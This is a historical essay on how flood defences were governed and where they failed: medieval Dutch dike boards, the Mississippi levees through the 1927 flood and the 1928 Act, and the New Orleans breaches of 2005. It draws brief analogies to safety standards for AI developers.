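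An owner who could not pay could lose his land. By sticking a spade in the dike, he gave up the land and escaped the debts attached to it. Johnston (1995), in *Ene zie borch tho bouwenn*, describes a rule of this kind in the old dike law of Humsterland, then an island in the north, where an owner who could no longer maintain his stretch surrendered it together with the adjoining field. In Flanders the count could expropriate anyone unable or unwilling to pay for dike repairs, and he usually let a large landowner take over the repairs and the land.

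The threat of losing land could persuade an owner to maintain his dike. A medieval farmer might have little cash, but he could not hide his fields, and they were usually worth more than the repair. Where the fields were worth less, the threat did not work, and the board was left with poor land and a dike that still needed repair.

At least one early law also called for an even dike. A text that Johnston dates to about the first half of the thirteenth century calls on the Frisians to build a sea dike around their whole country like "a golden hoop", with every rod (a few metres) equal to every other. He traces the text to the lands east of the river Lauwers, where the counts had lost almost all their power and no central administration ran the dikes. The people there had no common ruler, yet the text clearly demands a common standard. But it is closer to a manifesto than a building code, and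 "equal" may have meant only that owners of good and bad stretches had the same duties. It also doesn't show how high anyone actually built.

### Local boards with compulsory powers

A landowner could not leave the local dike board without giving up the land, and everybody had to contribute, from the smallest farmer to the bishop of Utrecht. Each board wrote the standard for its own dike, inspected the dike and punished those who fell short, while the landowners supplied the labour. Each board was therefore a central authority within its own area, but the country had no single authority over all the boards.

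From the later thirteenth century, the boards also had the backing of the counts of Holland and the bishops of Utrecht, who put their own officers in charge of prosecuting defaulters. Van der Linden thought this made the boards more effective, because an officer acting in the count's name could impose much heavier fines than a village sheriff could. But the northern communities managed without a count. They elected their board members and sometimes asked a neighbouring board's court to settle a question.

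Historians disagree about how much ordinary farmers did to create the regional boards. Soens (2023), in *De teloorgang van het poldermodel*, credits free farmers, who supplied the labour and money and held many of the offices. Milja van Tielhof, a historian of the boards whose book he was reviewing, disagreed in her reply, *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving* (2023). She pointed to the Alblasserwaard, east of Rotterdam, where the nobleman Willem van Brederode held nine scattered lordships. Each had to make concessions for a regional scheme, but his lands as a whole gained from it, so he helped to found a board. She doubted that any noble could have forced farmers to pay for works they thought useless. Her example suggests that agreement is easier when one party has something to lose along many stretches of dike.

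The West Frisian ring dike in North Holland, which runs for about 126 kilometres, is the closest case to a long dike without a single authority. The people of the region were treating it as a common concern by about 1250. They set up one board for the whole ring in 1405 and again in 1436, but both attempts failed, and the separate districts went on looking after their own parts. A long dike can therefore last for centuries under several bodies, each with compulsory power over its own section. But the case doesn't establish that the dike was even, so it falls just short of refuting the claim that evenness requires one authority.

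There is also evidence that imposing an authority can backfire. In the German principalities along the North Sea, rulers often forced communities to replace assigned stretches with common maintenance, and quite a few of these reforms collapsed, while Dutch reforms rarely did. Van Tielhof argues that Dutch rulers were too weak to impose reforms and had to offer ideas, subsidies and a setting for negotiation, so a reform went ahead only when the landowners would accept it. *Regional Planning in a Decentralised State* (2017), also by Van Tielhof, makes a related argument about drainage in sixteenth-century Holland. A regional system emerged there although the state could hardly coordinate the work or prevent free riding, and she attributes its emergence largely to established administrative practices.

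### Where the boards failed

Every owner on Anarchia had a piece of coast, but many of the people behind a real dike lived further inland and had no stretch to maintain. They could free ride, and van Tielhof regards free riding as the main problem in the history of Dutch water management.

The problem grew as drained peat shrank and the land sank. A dike that had once protected a few coastal farms could end up protecting a whole region, while the same farms still had to maintain it. Around 1700, many farmers near Amsterdam abandoned their land because the dike on the Zuiderzee, then an inlet of the North Sea, cost them too much. In Groningen, the Christmas flood of 1717 killed more than 2,000 people. Van Tielhof mainly blames the outdated rules that left farmers in coastal villages to maintain sea dikes on which much of the province depended.

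Soens instead argues that the 1717 flood was so damaging because landowners had embanked the salt marshes in front of the old dikes during the seventeenth century, and the marshes no longer weakened the waves. Van Tielhof replied that landowners had built only low summer dikes there before the flood, and that the real embankments came afterwards. If she is right, the weak point was more a problem of money than of engineering. The people responsible for the most expensive stretches of dike had the least help, and under Varian's model, the others should contribute in that situation.

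Getting the others to contribute could take a very long time. At Bunschoten, on the Zuiderzee, the group of landowners who paid for the dike grew in several steps, and every substantial step followed arbitration by an outsider: an abbot in 1301, a bishop in 1409, a high official in 1467 and a committee of the provincial government in 1603. Van Tielhof's hypothesis, first developed in *Forced Solidarity* (2015) and summarised by Soens, is that such an expansion needed a fairly developed rural economy, a hinterland large enough to be of real help, pressure from a higher authority and often a flood as well. Soens thinks this underrates farmers. In the fifteenth century the Riederland, a flood-prone district on the border of Groningen and East Frisia, several times obtained money for its dikes from a much larger area.

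Disputes between neighbouring boards and villages were worst under the Dutch Republic (late sixteenth century to 1795), which left most power with the provinces and towns. Van Tielhof found that many conflicts over water dragged on because nobody could make the parties compromise, and she thought officials of the earlier Burgundian and Habsburg rulers had done better. In 1751 men from Appeltern and three neighbouring villages fought at night over a local cross-dike, and one of them died. In France, royal officials intervened as soon as local landowners fell out. This settled disputes faster, but local people lost much more of their independence.

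Over the centuries, most boards replaced assigned stretches with a shared tax. Each landowner paid in proportion to his land, and the board hired labourers or contractors to maintain the whole dike. With one body doing the work, it was easier to keep the stretches alike, and the board could also tax inland owners. The change reached Flanders around 1280, but in some regions people still maintained their own stretches in the nineteenth century.

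In Flanders, a board responsible for every task could still fail badly. Soens, in *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain*, reports that what is now Zeeland Flanders lost 45 parishes to the water between the late thirteenth and the late sixteenth century. He doubts that worse storms or poor technology explain this. A farmer could repair a dike himself in a quiet month, but he had to pay the tax in cash within two or three weeks. From 1383 to 1410, a time of civil war, English raids and repeated floods, landowners in one district had to pay the value of more than 200 litres of wheat per hectare in one year out of three. Many small owners sold or lost their land. In the same district, the number of landowners per hundred hectares fell from 41 in 1388 to 14 in 1550.

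The new owners were often abbeys and townspeople who lived elsewhere and wanted rent. After the winter storms of 1565, the board of the Gaternisse district quickly repaired its dikes and raised some of them. The largest landowners thought this extravagant, and in 1566 they forbade even emergency repairs without their approval. In the safer district of Blankenberge, spending on water management never exceeded a tenth of the rent, but in dangerous places it could pass 40 per cent, and some abbeys gave up their land there. Soens says only that these changes may have been partly responsible for the floods. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that one body in charge is enough, because even if the board treated every stretch alike, the people who controlled its budget could keep the whole dike too weak.

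Other work on the region also finds that the burden was unequal. *Flood Security in the Medieval and Early Modern North Sea Area* (Soens, 2013) links the more frequent flood disasters of the later Middle Ages to a very uneven distribution of protection between social groups. *Sharing the Cost of Dike Maintenance in the South-Western Netherlands* (Van Cruyningen, 2017) describes how powerful groups in early modern societies used their hold on institutions to shift the cost of flood defences onto poorer people.

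### From 1798 to the flood of 1953

The national agency founded in 1798, now called Rijkswaterstaat, was supposed to centralise water management, but the boards refused to give up their independence and the agency came to work alongside them. In 1811, under French rule, a decree turned the boards into private associations, but they soon recovered their public powers. About 3,500 boards existed in 1850.

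On the night of 31 January 1953, a north-westerly storm and a spring tide drove the North Sea over dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands. The flood killed 1,836 people in the country. At Hook of Holland the water rose 3.85 metres above the national reference level, more than half a metre above the previous record. Until then, engineers had usually set dike heights by adding a margin to the highest known flood level. Investigators found that most breaches began when water ran over the top of a dike and washed away its steep landward slope. Many breaches were on the sheltered sides of the islands, where the dikes were lower than those facing the open sea.

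Many of the local boards in Zeeland were tiny and short of money, but they were not solely to blame. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national agency, had been warning since the late 1930s that many dikes were too low, and neither the state nor the boards had raised them in time. War and occupation had taken up much of the intervening period. The central agency understood the problem, but that did not help much while nobody had both the duty and the money to fix it.

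Within weeks, the government appointed the Delta Commission to decide what to do. The commission recommended that dikes in the densely populated west withstand a water level expected about once in 10,000 years, which at Hook of Holland meant five metres above the reference level. The mathematician David van Dantzig helped it weigh the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. Zeeland, with fewer people and less property to protect, received a less strict standard of once in 4,000 years. The state also paid for dams across most of the estuaries, which left far fewer kilometres of dike exposed to the sea.

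The boards then merged. In *Managing Water in an Urban Land*, TeBrake counted a fall from roughly 3,000 boards to about 25 in half a century, and since 2018 there have been 21. They still levy their own taxes and hold elections. On the Groningen coast, which flooded in 1717, one board now looks after 70 kilometres of sea dike and tests its dikes every six years, according to Noorderzijlvest's *Maintenance of dykes and flood embankments*.

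Parliament now sets the standards for the main dikes, and the boards test and strengthen the dikes under the supervision of a national inspectorate. The state pays half the cost of strengthening. The boards pay the other half, mostly through a common fund, so a board bears only about a tenth of the cost of its own project. Sharing the cost this way greatly reduces the problem that ruined the coastal farmers of Groningen.

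### Equal protection from unequal dikes

The standards set after the 1953 flood specified the water level a dike had to withstand. A dike can also fail at a lower level, for instance when water seeps underneath and carries away the sand it stands on, so two dikes of equal height can differ greatly in safety. Since 2017, Dutch law has instead set a maximum probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, counting every way it might fail.

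The law starts from a minimum level of protection for people. By 2050, nobody who lives behind a main dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. If P is the yearly probability that the stretch fails, e is the share of people who get away in time, and m is the share of those left behind who die, then the condition is

P × (1 − e) × m ≤ 1/100,000.

In a hypothetical example, one stretch of dike runs along a river and another along the sea. If the river dike failed, the water would rise slowly and stay shallow, and people would have several days' warning. The sea dike protects a deep polder, low land enclosed by dikes, which would fill quickly after a storm that gave little warning.

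| | River dike | Sea dike |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who get away in time | 75% | 25% |
| Deaths among those who stay | 0.4% | 4% |
| A resident's chance of dying if the dike fails | 0.1% | 3% |
| Highest acceptable chance of failure per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| A resident's chance of dying per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The two residents are equally safe only if the sea dike is thirty times less likely to fail than the river dike. If the law allowed each dike to fail once in 100 years, the polder resident would face thirty times the other's risk. If it allowed each to fail only once in 3,000 years, the river dike would be far safer than the minimum requires, and the extra money spent on it might do more good elsewhere.

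The limits range from 1 in 100 a year on some stretches of the Meuse to 1 in 30,000 or stricter on a few stretches elsewhere. The Dutch promise everybody the same minimum protection, but many limits are stricter than that minimum requires because the law also considers economic damage and the chance that many people would die at once. People behind a dike that protects a large city may therefore be much safer than people in a quiet river valley.

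Under a shared limit on risk, dikes must be stronger where a breach would do much more harm, because equal dikes would give people unequal protection. The old demand that every rod be equal still makes sense along one bank with the same land behind it, where a low stretch endangers everybody. AI developers under a shared limit on risk would likewise need stronger precautions where a failure would do more harm, but somebody would have to estimate the probabilities. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and can drill into the soil under a dike, and they still find some kinds of failure hard to predict. There is no comparable record for the worst AI accidents.

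## The lower Mississippi levees, from the 1840s to 1928

Landowners on the lower Mississippi began under much the same rule as medieval Dutch farmers: each had to maintain the levee in front of their own land. French settlers built the first levee, three feet high, at New Orleans in 1717. In 1743 the colonial government ordered owners to finish their stretches within months or forfeit their land. As Saikku recounts in *The Federal Government and Flood Control in the Lower Mississippi Valley*, officials otherwise did little more than inspect the levees occasionally.

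The American states kept the rule. *Water Removal Institutions in the Lower Mississippi River Valley* (Edwards and Thurman, 2025) describes an 1838 Mississippi state law, modelled on Louisiana's, that fined planters who neglected their levees and inspectors who neglected their duties. If an owner lived elsewhere and officials could not reach him, the county hired the lowest bidder to do the work and charged the cost to the land.

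This arrangement had the same weakness as the one on the Groningen coast. A riverfront levee also protected plantations further inland, whose owners paid nothing towards it. A flood in 1844 showed that the riverfront owners could not manage alone. In 1846 Mississippi began to tax the land behind the levees in proportion to the benefit it received, and in 1848 the state allowed Tunica County to tax all its land at up to three cents an acre.

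The states also set up levee districts, public bodies that build and maintain the levees protecting a particular area. Over time the districts gained the power to tax, to borrow and to take land for levees, which made them much like Dutch water boards. Congress helped in 1849 and 1850 by giving the states millions of acres of unsold swampland, which they were to sell to pay for levees and drains. Saikku notes that frauds and scandals plagued the resulting programmes.

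Enslaved people did much of the work, as planters could pay their levee tax in labour by sending them to dig. Davis (2018), in *Levees, Slavery, and Maintenance*, argues that the whole system depended on this forced labour. After emancipation, freed workers refused to do such dangerous "mud work" without proper wages. The tax base had also collapsed, with farm property in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana falling in value from about $607 million in 1860 to $214 million in 1870.

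### Three states with three sets of rules

Louisiana, Arkansas and Mississippi each had their own standards for the size of a levee and what it should consist of, according to O'Brien (2002), in *Making the Mississippi River Over Again*. They also organised and paid for the work differently, as Saikku's account shows:

| | Using the swampland grants | Rebuilding after the Civil War |
|---|---|---|
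| Louisiana | A central state body developed the levees | The state hired a private company |
| Arkansas | A central state body developed the levees | The state issued bonds |
| Mississippi | Each river county decided how to use its share | Levee districts borrowed against the future value of the protected land |

State engineers could write a standard, but Davis found that enforcing it was nearly impossible, and no state had any say over its neighbour's levees. Louisianans often complained about lax standards just over the border in Arkansas. They had good reason, because a low basin runs south from Arkansas into Louisiana, and water that broke through in Arkansas could arrive behind Louisiana's levees.

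By the late 1850s, the valley had about 2,000 miles of levees, which had cost more than $40 million. They averaged only about four feet high, with large gaps between them. Floods in 1858 and 1859 wrecked much of the line, which broke in at least 32 places in 1859 alone.

In 1861, two army engineers, Andrew Humphreys and Henry Abbot, published the most thorough study of the river up to that time. In a passage that Edwards and Thurman quote, they blamed levee failures on arrangements under which one district could flood because another had inadequate laws or carried them out badly, rather than on "inherent difficulties in the construction of works of protection".

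A federal commission under General Gouverneur Warren agreed in 1875. It compared the valley's defenders to an army that was "a simple aggregation of independent companies", and proposed six large districts under a common board of engineers. But it also observed that the states had never attempted systematic cooperation. The early Mississippi is therefore good evidence that separate authorities, left alone, will build an uneven levee, but much weaker evidence that they could not have agreed on a common standard, since nobody had seriously tried.

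### How a better levee can flood a neighbour

Unlike a higher dike on Hirshleifer's island, which never hurts anybody else, a higher levee on a river can hurt people downstream and on the opposite bank, because the water it keeps off one side raises the river for them.

Suppose the levees on both banks are 20 feet high, and a flood would reach 22 feet if both held. Owners on the west bank raise theirs to 23 feet. The river then runs over the east levee and breaks it. Much of the water escapes to the east, so the river drops and the west bank stays dry. Owners on the east bank rebuild to 25 feet, and in the next big flood the west levee may break instead. Each side has spent money on protection that works partly by flooding the other.

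This happened along parts of the Mississippi. Thomas Dabney, the chief engineer of the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta Levee District in north-west Mississippi, called flood control "a desperate contest between opposite sides of the river". The YMD Levee Board's *Levee History* describes how the district's officials watched the levees go up on the Arkansas shore, knowing they would have to raise their own.

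Roos reports that in 1846 a Louisiana state engineer, P. O. Hébert, warned that every extension of the levees upriver increased the danger to New Orleans. The civil engineer Charles Ellet listed the spread of levees among the main causes of worsening floods in his 1852 *Report on the Overflows of the Delta of the Mississippi*. The levees also worsened flooding near the mouths of tributaries, where they had to stop to let the smaller river out. When the Mississippi was high, it backed up through the gap. Plantations on the lower Yazoo had once flooded about as often as their neighbours, but they flooded more often as the main levees grew.

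So the weakest-link model describes only part of the problem. People on one bank who share a single basin all want the lowest stretch of their levee raised, but they may be glad that the levee across the river is lower than theirs. Sharing information and building trust can solve an assurance problem, but they will not stop the two banks from competing to build the higher levee. Somebody has to persuade or compel both banks to stop, or decide where the extra water should go. This rivalry is a better argument for an authority over the whole river than the weakest point in a levee.

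### What the Mississippi River Commission controlled

Congress created the Mississippi River Commission on 28 June 1879. Its seven members were three army engineers, an official of the Coast and Geodetic Survey, and three civilians. Its instructions were to plan how to improve navigation and "prevent destructive floods" (reprinted in Moore, 1972, *Improvement of the Lower Mississippi River and Tributaries*). The commission could make surveys and plans, but the founding act gave it no authority to build anything.

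The Commission asked for $5.3 million for its first year of works and got $1 million. Many members of Congress thought the federal government should not be protecting private farmland, and from 1881 until 1890 Congress forbade the Commission to spend anything on levees except to improve the channel for shipping. The Commission got round this by relying on a theory, popular among engineers, that a river confined between levees would scour its own bed deeper. This allowed it to justify levees as aids to navigation and treat any protection for the land behind them as incidental.

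The next great flood, in 1882, broke the levees in 284 places. Delegates from the levee districts then asked the Commission for help. They needed about $1.66 million for repairs and could offer only $430,000. The Commission voted $1.3 million to close the gaps. When the Secretary of War asked whether this was legal, the Commission explained in another resolution that the work was for the benefit of navigation.

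The Commission also set a common standard, called the 1882 grade, which required the levees to carry a flow like that of 1882 with three feet to spare. Camillo and Pearcy (2004), in *Upon Their Shoulders*, an official history of the Commission, note that its own committee had warned that levees built for ordinary floods would not protect the land during great ones.

From then on, the Commission wrote specifications, coordinated the work and distributed federal money, while the districts provided the land. The districts also paid most of the cost. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *MRT Levees*, local interests spent more than $91 million on levees between 1882 and 1914, over three times what the federal government spent. The districts had their own engineers, some of whom set demanding standards. After the flood of 1903, Dabney raised the levees in the northern part of his district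 to two feet above the highest water he expected once both banks had complete levees.

Record floods in 1912 and 1913 led the Commission to adopt a standard for much larger levees in 1914. Near Greenville, Mississippi, a typical levee built in 1882 was 8 feet high. The new standard required 22 feet and about thirteen times as much earth. The Commission thought finishing the system to this standard would cost $57 million. The landowners, who were already struggling to pay, campaigned for federal help.

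They got it in the Flood Control Act of 1917, the first to provide federal money openly for flood control. It authorised $45 million. Local districts had to add at least one dollar for every two that the Commission put into a levee. They also still had to supply the land and maintain the finished levee.

By the 1920s, a central body wrote the standard for the main levees and the federal government paid for most of the new work. Upkeep remained local. As far as the histories show, the Commission had no large force of inspectors with power to fine a district. Its main leverage over the districts was probably federal funding.

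### Levees only

The Commission got its bad reputation from a policy called "levees only", which relied on levees to hold the whole flood, without reservoirs to store water or artificial outlets to let it escape.

Camillo and Pearcy argue that the Commission didn't start out believing this. In the early 1880s it wanted to close gaps in the levees and was sceptical about reservoirs, but it kept the Atchafalaya River open as a natural outlet to the Gulf of Mexico and left low areas along the tributaries to store floodwater. One member, James Eads, resigned in 1883 because he thought the plan too timid. He had wanted to close the Atchafalaya as well, so that the river's full flow would scour the main channel.

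Historians working for the Army Corps of Engineers think politics and money did much to turn a cautious plan into a doctrine. Congress rarely provided enough money for anything but levees, and the Commission's strongest supporters there wanted levees built at once and opposed expensive alternatives. By the late 1890s, the Commission had stopped debating other methods. The historians' ties to the Corps may help explain why they put much of the blame on Congress, but their account is consistent with the recorded restrictions on spending.

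The doctrine also spread geographically as Congress extended the Commission's authority over levees up the river to Cape Girardeau, Missouri, in 1906 and to Rock Island, Illinois, in 1913, and later to stretches of several tributaries. In a 1913 report, the Commission's president considered reforestation, reservoirs, outlets, floodways and cut-offs (shorter channels across a river's bends), and rejected them all in favour of levees. New Orleans then asked for an emergency spillway to let water out of the river before it reached dangerous heights. The Commission examined six sites and found none suitable.

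Meanwhile, the river was losing its natural outlets. The Commission agreed to close Bayou Lafourche in Louisiana in 1904. In 1921, at the request of a local levee district, workers closed the gap at Cypress Creek in Arkansas, through which high water had always escaped into the basin to the west. The next year, the river below Cypress Creek rose higher than ever before, although it carried less water than in 1912 or 1916. Landowners downstream blamed the closure. The Commission defended its levees, and it and the Army Corps of Engineers helped defeat proposals for a national hydraulic laboratory that might have tested other ideas.

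The Commission made a small concession in 1925, when it let the New Orleans levee district build an emergency spillway downstream of the city. But in its annual report for 1926 it wrote that the levee system was "now in condition to prevent the destructive effects of floods".

### The flood of 1927

Heavy rain began that autumn and continued into the spring. Three waves of floodwater came down the valley, each over ground that was already saturated. The levees broke in hundreds of places, and 17 of the major breaks were on federal levees. The floods covered about 23,000 square miles, killed hundreds of people and left some 637,000 homeless.

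On 29 April 1927 the authorities dynamited the levee at Caernarvon, downstream from New Orleans, to lower the river at the city. The plan worked, and the water flooded Plaquemines and St Bernard parishes instead. In effect the authorities chose where the levee would fail, and the people who lived behind it became refugees.

The levees of 1927 were much bigger and more uniform than those of 1858. Levees had done well in lesser floods, and in 1898 a high flood passed from Cairo, Illinois, to the Gulf without a single break. The main trouble in 1927 was that the common standard was too low for the flood, so even levees that met it could fail. The Commission had designed for the last great flood on record, much as Dutch engineers did before 1953, and had relied on the same method along the whole river.

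Suppose ten districts each estimate the worst flood they will face, and each has a one in five chance of guessing too low. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one district builds its levees too low. If one office sets a common standard for all ten and is no better at estimating than they are, that chance falls to 20 per cent, but when the office guesses too low, all ten districts build too low. On average, two districts in ten build too low in either case.

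If all ten districts share one basin, so that a single break floods everybody, the central office is clearly better. But the land behind the Mississippi levees is divided into several large basins. There, average damage might be the same under both arrangements, but with a central office the bad years would be fewer and much worse, with few dry neighbours left to help. Separate districts may also learn more, because after a flood they can see whose method worked. After decades of building only levees, people in the valley had very little experience with artificial outlets to learn from.

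The example makes the separate districts look better than they should in one respect, because their mistakes were not really independent. Many local engineers believed in levees as firmly as the Commission did. Around 1901, C. H. West, the chief engineer of the Mississippi Levee District, wrote that three more feet of height and a stronger base would protect against any flood people could expect. A district had also asked for the closure of Cypress Creek. The Commission added official backing for this belief along the whole river and turned down most doubters, including New Orleans.

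AI developers who share a safety standard would face a similar danger. If the people who wrote a common test failed to think of some way a model could do harm, every developer that relied on the test would miss it.

### What the 1928 Act changed

Congress passed a new Flood Control Act on 15 May 1928. It authorised $325 million for a plan by Major General Edgar Jadwin, head of the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps would raise and strengthen the levees but also build floodways, which are strips of land between levees that carry part of a flood away from the main river. The plan included floodways in Missouri, in the Boeuf basin of Arkansas and Louisiana, and along the Atchafalaya, as well as a spillway above New Orleans. Engineers also began designing for a hypothetical flood larger than any on record, instead of for the last big one.

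Jadwin gave up the idea that every stretch should be equally high. At the head of the Boeuf floodway he wanted a "fuseplug", a section of levee left lower than the rest so that it would give way first in a great flood. A weak point does much less harm if engineers have chosen it in advance and cleared a path for the water behind it.

The Act also changed who paid. It endorsed local contributions in principle but required none for the main project, on the grounds that local people had already spent about $292 million and that most of the water came from other states. The districts still had to provide the land for levees on the main river free of charge, although Congress agreed in 1934 to reimburse them. The Corps could not start building until the districts promised to maintain the levees. The districts also still owed a third of the cost of certain works outside the main project.

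The Commission lost most of its independence. The Chief of Engineers now planned and directed the work, and the Commission became an advisory body, though its president ran the project for the Corps.

Even with this authority, the government needed people to accept its decisions about sending water across their land. Landowners in the Boeuf basin did not want the river sent across their farms, especially since the Act offered them very little compensation. They fought the floodway until Congress dropped it in 1936. Congress replaced it with a smaller one, then abandoned that too in 1941 in favour of higher levees. But the floodway in Missouri and the spillway above New Orleans did go ahead, and engineers used both in the great flood of 1937.

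### Did local control fail?

In the usual account, as Davis describes it, quarrelling levee boards ran a piecemeal system until the 1927 flood proved that local control had failed and the river needed a single, military-scale solution. Edwards and Thurman attribute a similar view to the Army Corps of Engineers, which has an obvious interest in it.

They argue nearly the opposite, that the levee districts had largely succeeded by 1927 and that this success drew the federal government in. By making the lowlands farmable, the districts attracted large cotton plantations and put far more property in the river's path. Richer planters had more political influence, and the districts, already organised, could lobby for them. The landowners who campaigned after the floods of 1912 and 1913 wanted federal money more than federal expertise. After 1927 they got the money without having to match it. The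 plantations had also drawn in black workers, who suffered most in the 1927 flood and presumably had little say in any of this.

To test the argument, Edwards and Thurman used the agricultural censuses from 1860 to 1969. They compared 39 lowland counties in Louisiana, Arkansas, Mississippi and Missouri with counties in the same states outside the river's lowlands. For each census they estimated how far the gap between the two groups had changed since 1900. In simplified form, the model is

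Y = β_t × lowland + county effect + state-and-year effect + error,

where Y is an outcome such as the value of an acre of farmland, "lowland" is 1 for a lowland county and 0 for any other, and β_t is the extra value in census year t, compared with 1900. As in the study of southern Iraq, the comparison removes lasting differences between places and changes that they shared, in this case across a state.

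From 1870 to 1890, farmland in the lowland counties carried no premium over other farmland in the same state. By 1920 it was worth over $600 an acre more, in 2020 dollars. The share of land that farmers had cleared and improved also rose quickly after 1900, and cotton production surged in the 1920s. All but one of the levee districts in these counties had formed by 1910, so the timing is consistent with the districts contributing to these gains.

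The results are good evidence that the lowlands were prospering before 1927, and so evidence against the idea that local flood control had simply failed. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible for that prosperity. The Commission had been setting standards and sharing out federal money since 1882. Edwards and Thurman assume that buyers did not expect major federal help, but the 1917 Act had passed three years before the 1920 census. Railways and timber companies were also promoting land in the region, and high cotton prices would have raised land values most where cotton grew best. The paper is also a draft, and Edwards and Thurman had not yet worked out why its comparison group shrinks from 205 counties in 1910 to 139 in 1959.

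Land values also cannot measure whether a levee is equally strong along its length. A buyer cares about the soil, the taxes and the chance of a flood over the years he expects to own the farm. Land behind an otherwise strong levee with one weak stretch could sell for a high price if buyers did not know about the weakness, or if recent floods had been small. In 1926 even the Commission thought the levees were ready, so farmers could hardly have priced in a danger that it had missed.

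The river was no longer under local control in 1927, although both accounts judge local control by that year's flood. The Mississippi River Commission, a central body, had been writing the levee standard for 45 years and had approved several of the worst decisions, such as closing outlets and refusing spillways. The districts had shown that they could tax, build and make the land worth farming, but they never agreed on whose land should flood when there was too much water. Before 1928, the Commission had not settled that question either.

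The northern part of the Mississippi Delta, which Dabney's local district had protected for decades, did not flood in 1927. Edwards and Thurman suggest that investment in its levees may be the reason. The area may also have been lucky, since a levee break in one place lowers the river nearby.

### The levees today

Federal and local bodies still share the work. The Army Corps of Engineers sets the standard, builds the main levees and inspects them every year. The levee districts mow the grass, fill holes and clear ditches at their own expense. The levees must stand at least three feet above the flood that the Corps has designed for, and more around New Orleans, where separate hurricane defences designed by the Corps failed in 2005. In the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta district, the average levee height has grown from about 8 feet in 1884 to about 40 feet, according to the YMD Levee Board.

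A single federal standard has not made the levees uniform. Nelson (2019), in *Breaching the levee*, quotes a report that supporters of the project wanted at least $7 billion more, partly to raise 370 miles of levees and floodwalls. They had been asking for years, while others wanted to spend the money on different projects.

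## New Orleans in 2005: one federal designer, uneven protection

The flooding of New Orleans in 2005 tests whether central authority is sufficient. When Hurricane Katrina reached the city on 29 August, a single federal agency had been in charge of designing and building its hurricane defences for forty years. The levees and walls broke in about 50 places within a few hours, and most of the city flooded. According to the Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006), the official death count in New Orleans and southern Louisiana had reached 1,293 by July 2006, and damage estimates for greater New Orleans ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion.

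These defences are separate from the Mississippi levees, which hold back floods from upstream. The river levees in the city held in 2005. A hurricane drives seawater in from the Gulf of Mexico, and this storm surge can enter the shipping canals east of the city and Lake Pontchartrain, a large tidal basin to the north.

### Who did what

Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965. That year, Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to design and build a system to protect the land around Lake Pontchartrain. By 2005 the system included about 125 miles of levees. All of it had to withstand the same hypothetical storm, the worst that the Corps considered reasonably characteristic of the region. In *Hurricane Protection*, a statement to the Senate from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, Mittal (2005) said such a storm could be expected about once in 200 years.

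The Corps handed each finished section over to one of four local levee districts, which cut the grass, cleared debris and made repairs.

| Task | Who did it before 2005 |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Congress chose the level of protection, and the Corps turned it into designs |
| Inspecting | The Corps inspected the districts' maintenance every year, but no outside board reviewed the Corps's own tests |
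| Punishing | The Corps could complain to the governor about a district or take it to court |
| Paying | Congress paid 70 per cent of construction, year by year, and state and local bodies paid 30 per cent and the cost of upkeep |

Mittal (2005), in *Army Corps of Engineers*, told a House subcommittee that the original plan was to finish the project in 1978 for $85 million. By 2005 the estimate had risen to $738 million, partly because of inflation and design changes, and the completion date was 2015. Congress had provided $15 million to $20 million a year in the mid-1990s but only $5 million to $7 million a year in the three years before Katrina. At that rate, Congress would have needed another 10 to 14 years to provide the remaining $70 million of the federal share.

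When the storm came, the system was about 90 per cent complete in New Orleans itself, 70 per cent in neighbouring Jefferson Parish and 60 per cent in St. Charles Parish, where the levees still had gaps.

### Low stretches and sinking ground

The Corps set up the official investigation, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Taskforce, in October 2005. The taskforce worked for more than 44 months, according to ENR's *Katrina Disaster, Risk Study Ends Monumental Work*. An outside panel from the American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed the taskforce's findings and published its own account, *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (2007).

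The taskforce concluded that all but four of the 50 major breaches began when water ran over the top and washed away the soil. East of the city, the surge was higher than the Corps had designed for, so it would have overtopped some levees even at their full height. The levees there also varied in strength. Those built of sandy dredged soil washed away, while those built of well-packed clay often survived overtopping.

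Many stretches were also lower than the Corps had intended, partly because the designers assumed that zero on the surveyors' height scale matched local sea level. The sea was higher than that, so some walls along the drainage canals were one to two feet too low when they were finished.

The ground was also sinking. On the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, a shipping channel in the east of the city, the Corps had designed the floodwalls to stand 15 feet above sea level. By 2005 their tops were at about 12 to 13 feet, and the surge there reached about 14 feet. At their intended height the walls would have stood just above the surge, though waves would still have splashed over.

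It was not clear who should have raised the levees that had settled. A Corps official told Mittal's office that settling after a levee was finished was not a design or construction flaw, so the districts were responsible for it as part of ordinary maintenance. But in 2005 the Corps listed levee enlargements among the work it could not afford, and noted that several levees had settled and needed raising. Its inspectors had rated every completed section acceptable each year from 2001 to 2004. They checked by eye whether a district was maintaining its levee, so a district could pass every inspection even if its levee was sinking.

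Some breaches also began at the joints between sections, where an earth levee met a concrete wall and the water scoured away the softer earth. *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee* (Rogers, Kemp and colleagues, 2015) describes the oddest joint, at the inland end of the Orleans Avenue drainage canal. For about 100 feet beside an old pumping station, the bank was five to six feet lower than the adjoining new floodwalls. Finishing the wall would probably have brought down the station's brick walls unless someone reinforced them first. The levee board, the city's water board, the state transport department and possibly the federal highway agency would have had to coordinate the work, and they had not settled how to do it when Katrina arrived.

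Water poured through this gap and lowered the level in the canal. This is partly why the floodwalls there survived. The gap worked a little like the fuseplug that General Jadwin had wanted on the Mississippi, except that nobody had planned it or cleared a path for the water.

### Why the canal walls broke

The most damaging failures in the city centre had little to do with height. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, so pumps push rainwater into three drainage canals that lead to the lake. During a hurricane, the surge can come up these canals into the middle of the city. To contain the surge, the Corps raised the canal banks in the 1990s, mostly with I-walls, which are thin walls on steel sheets driven into the top of an earth levee. I-walls cost about a third as much as T-walls, which stand on a broad base supported by piles.

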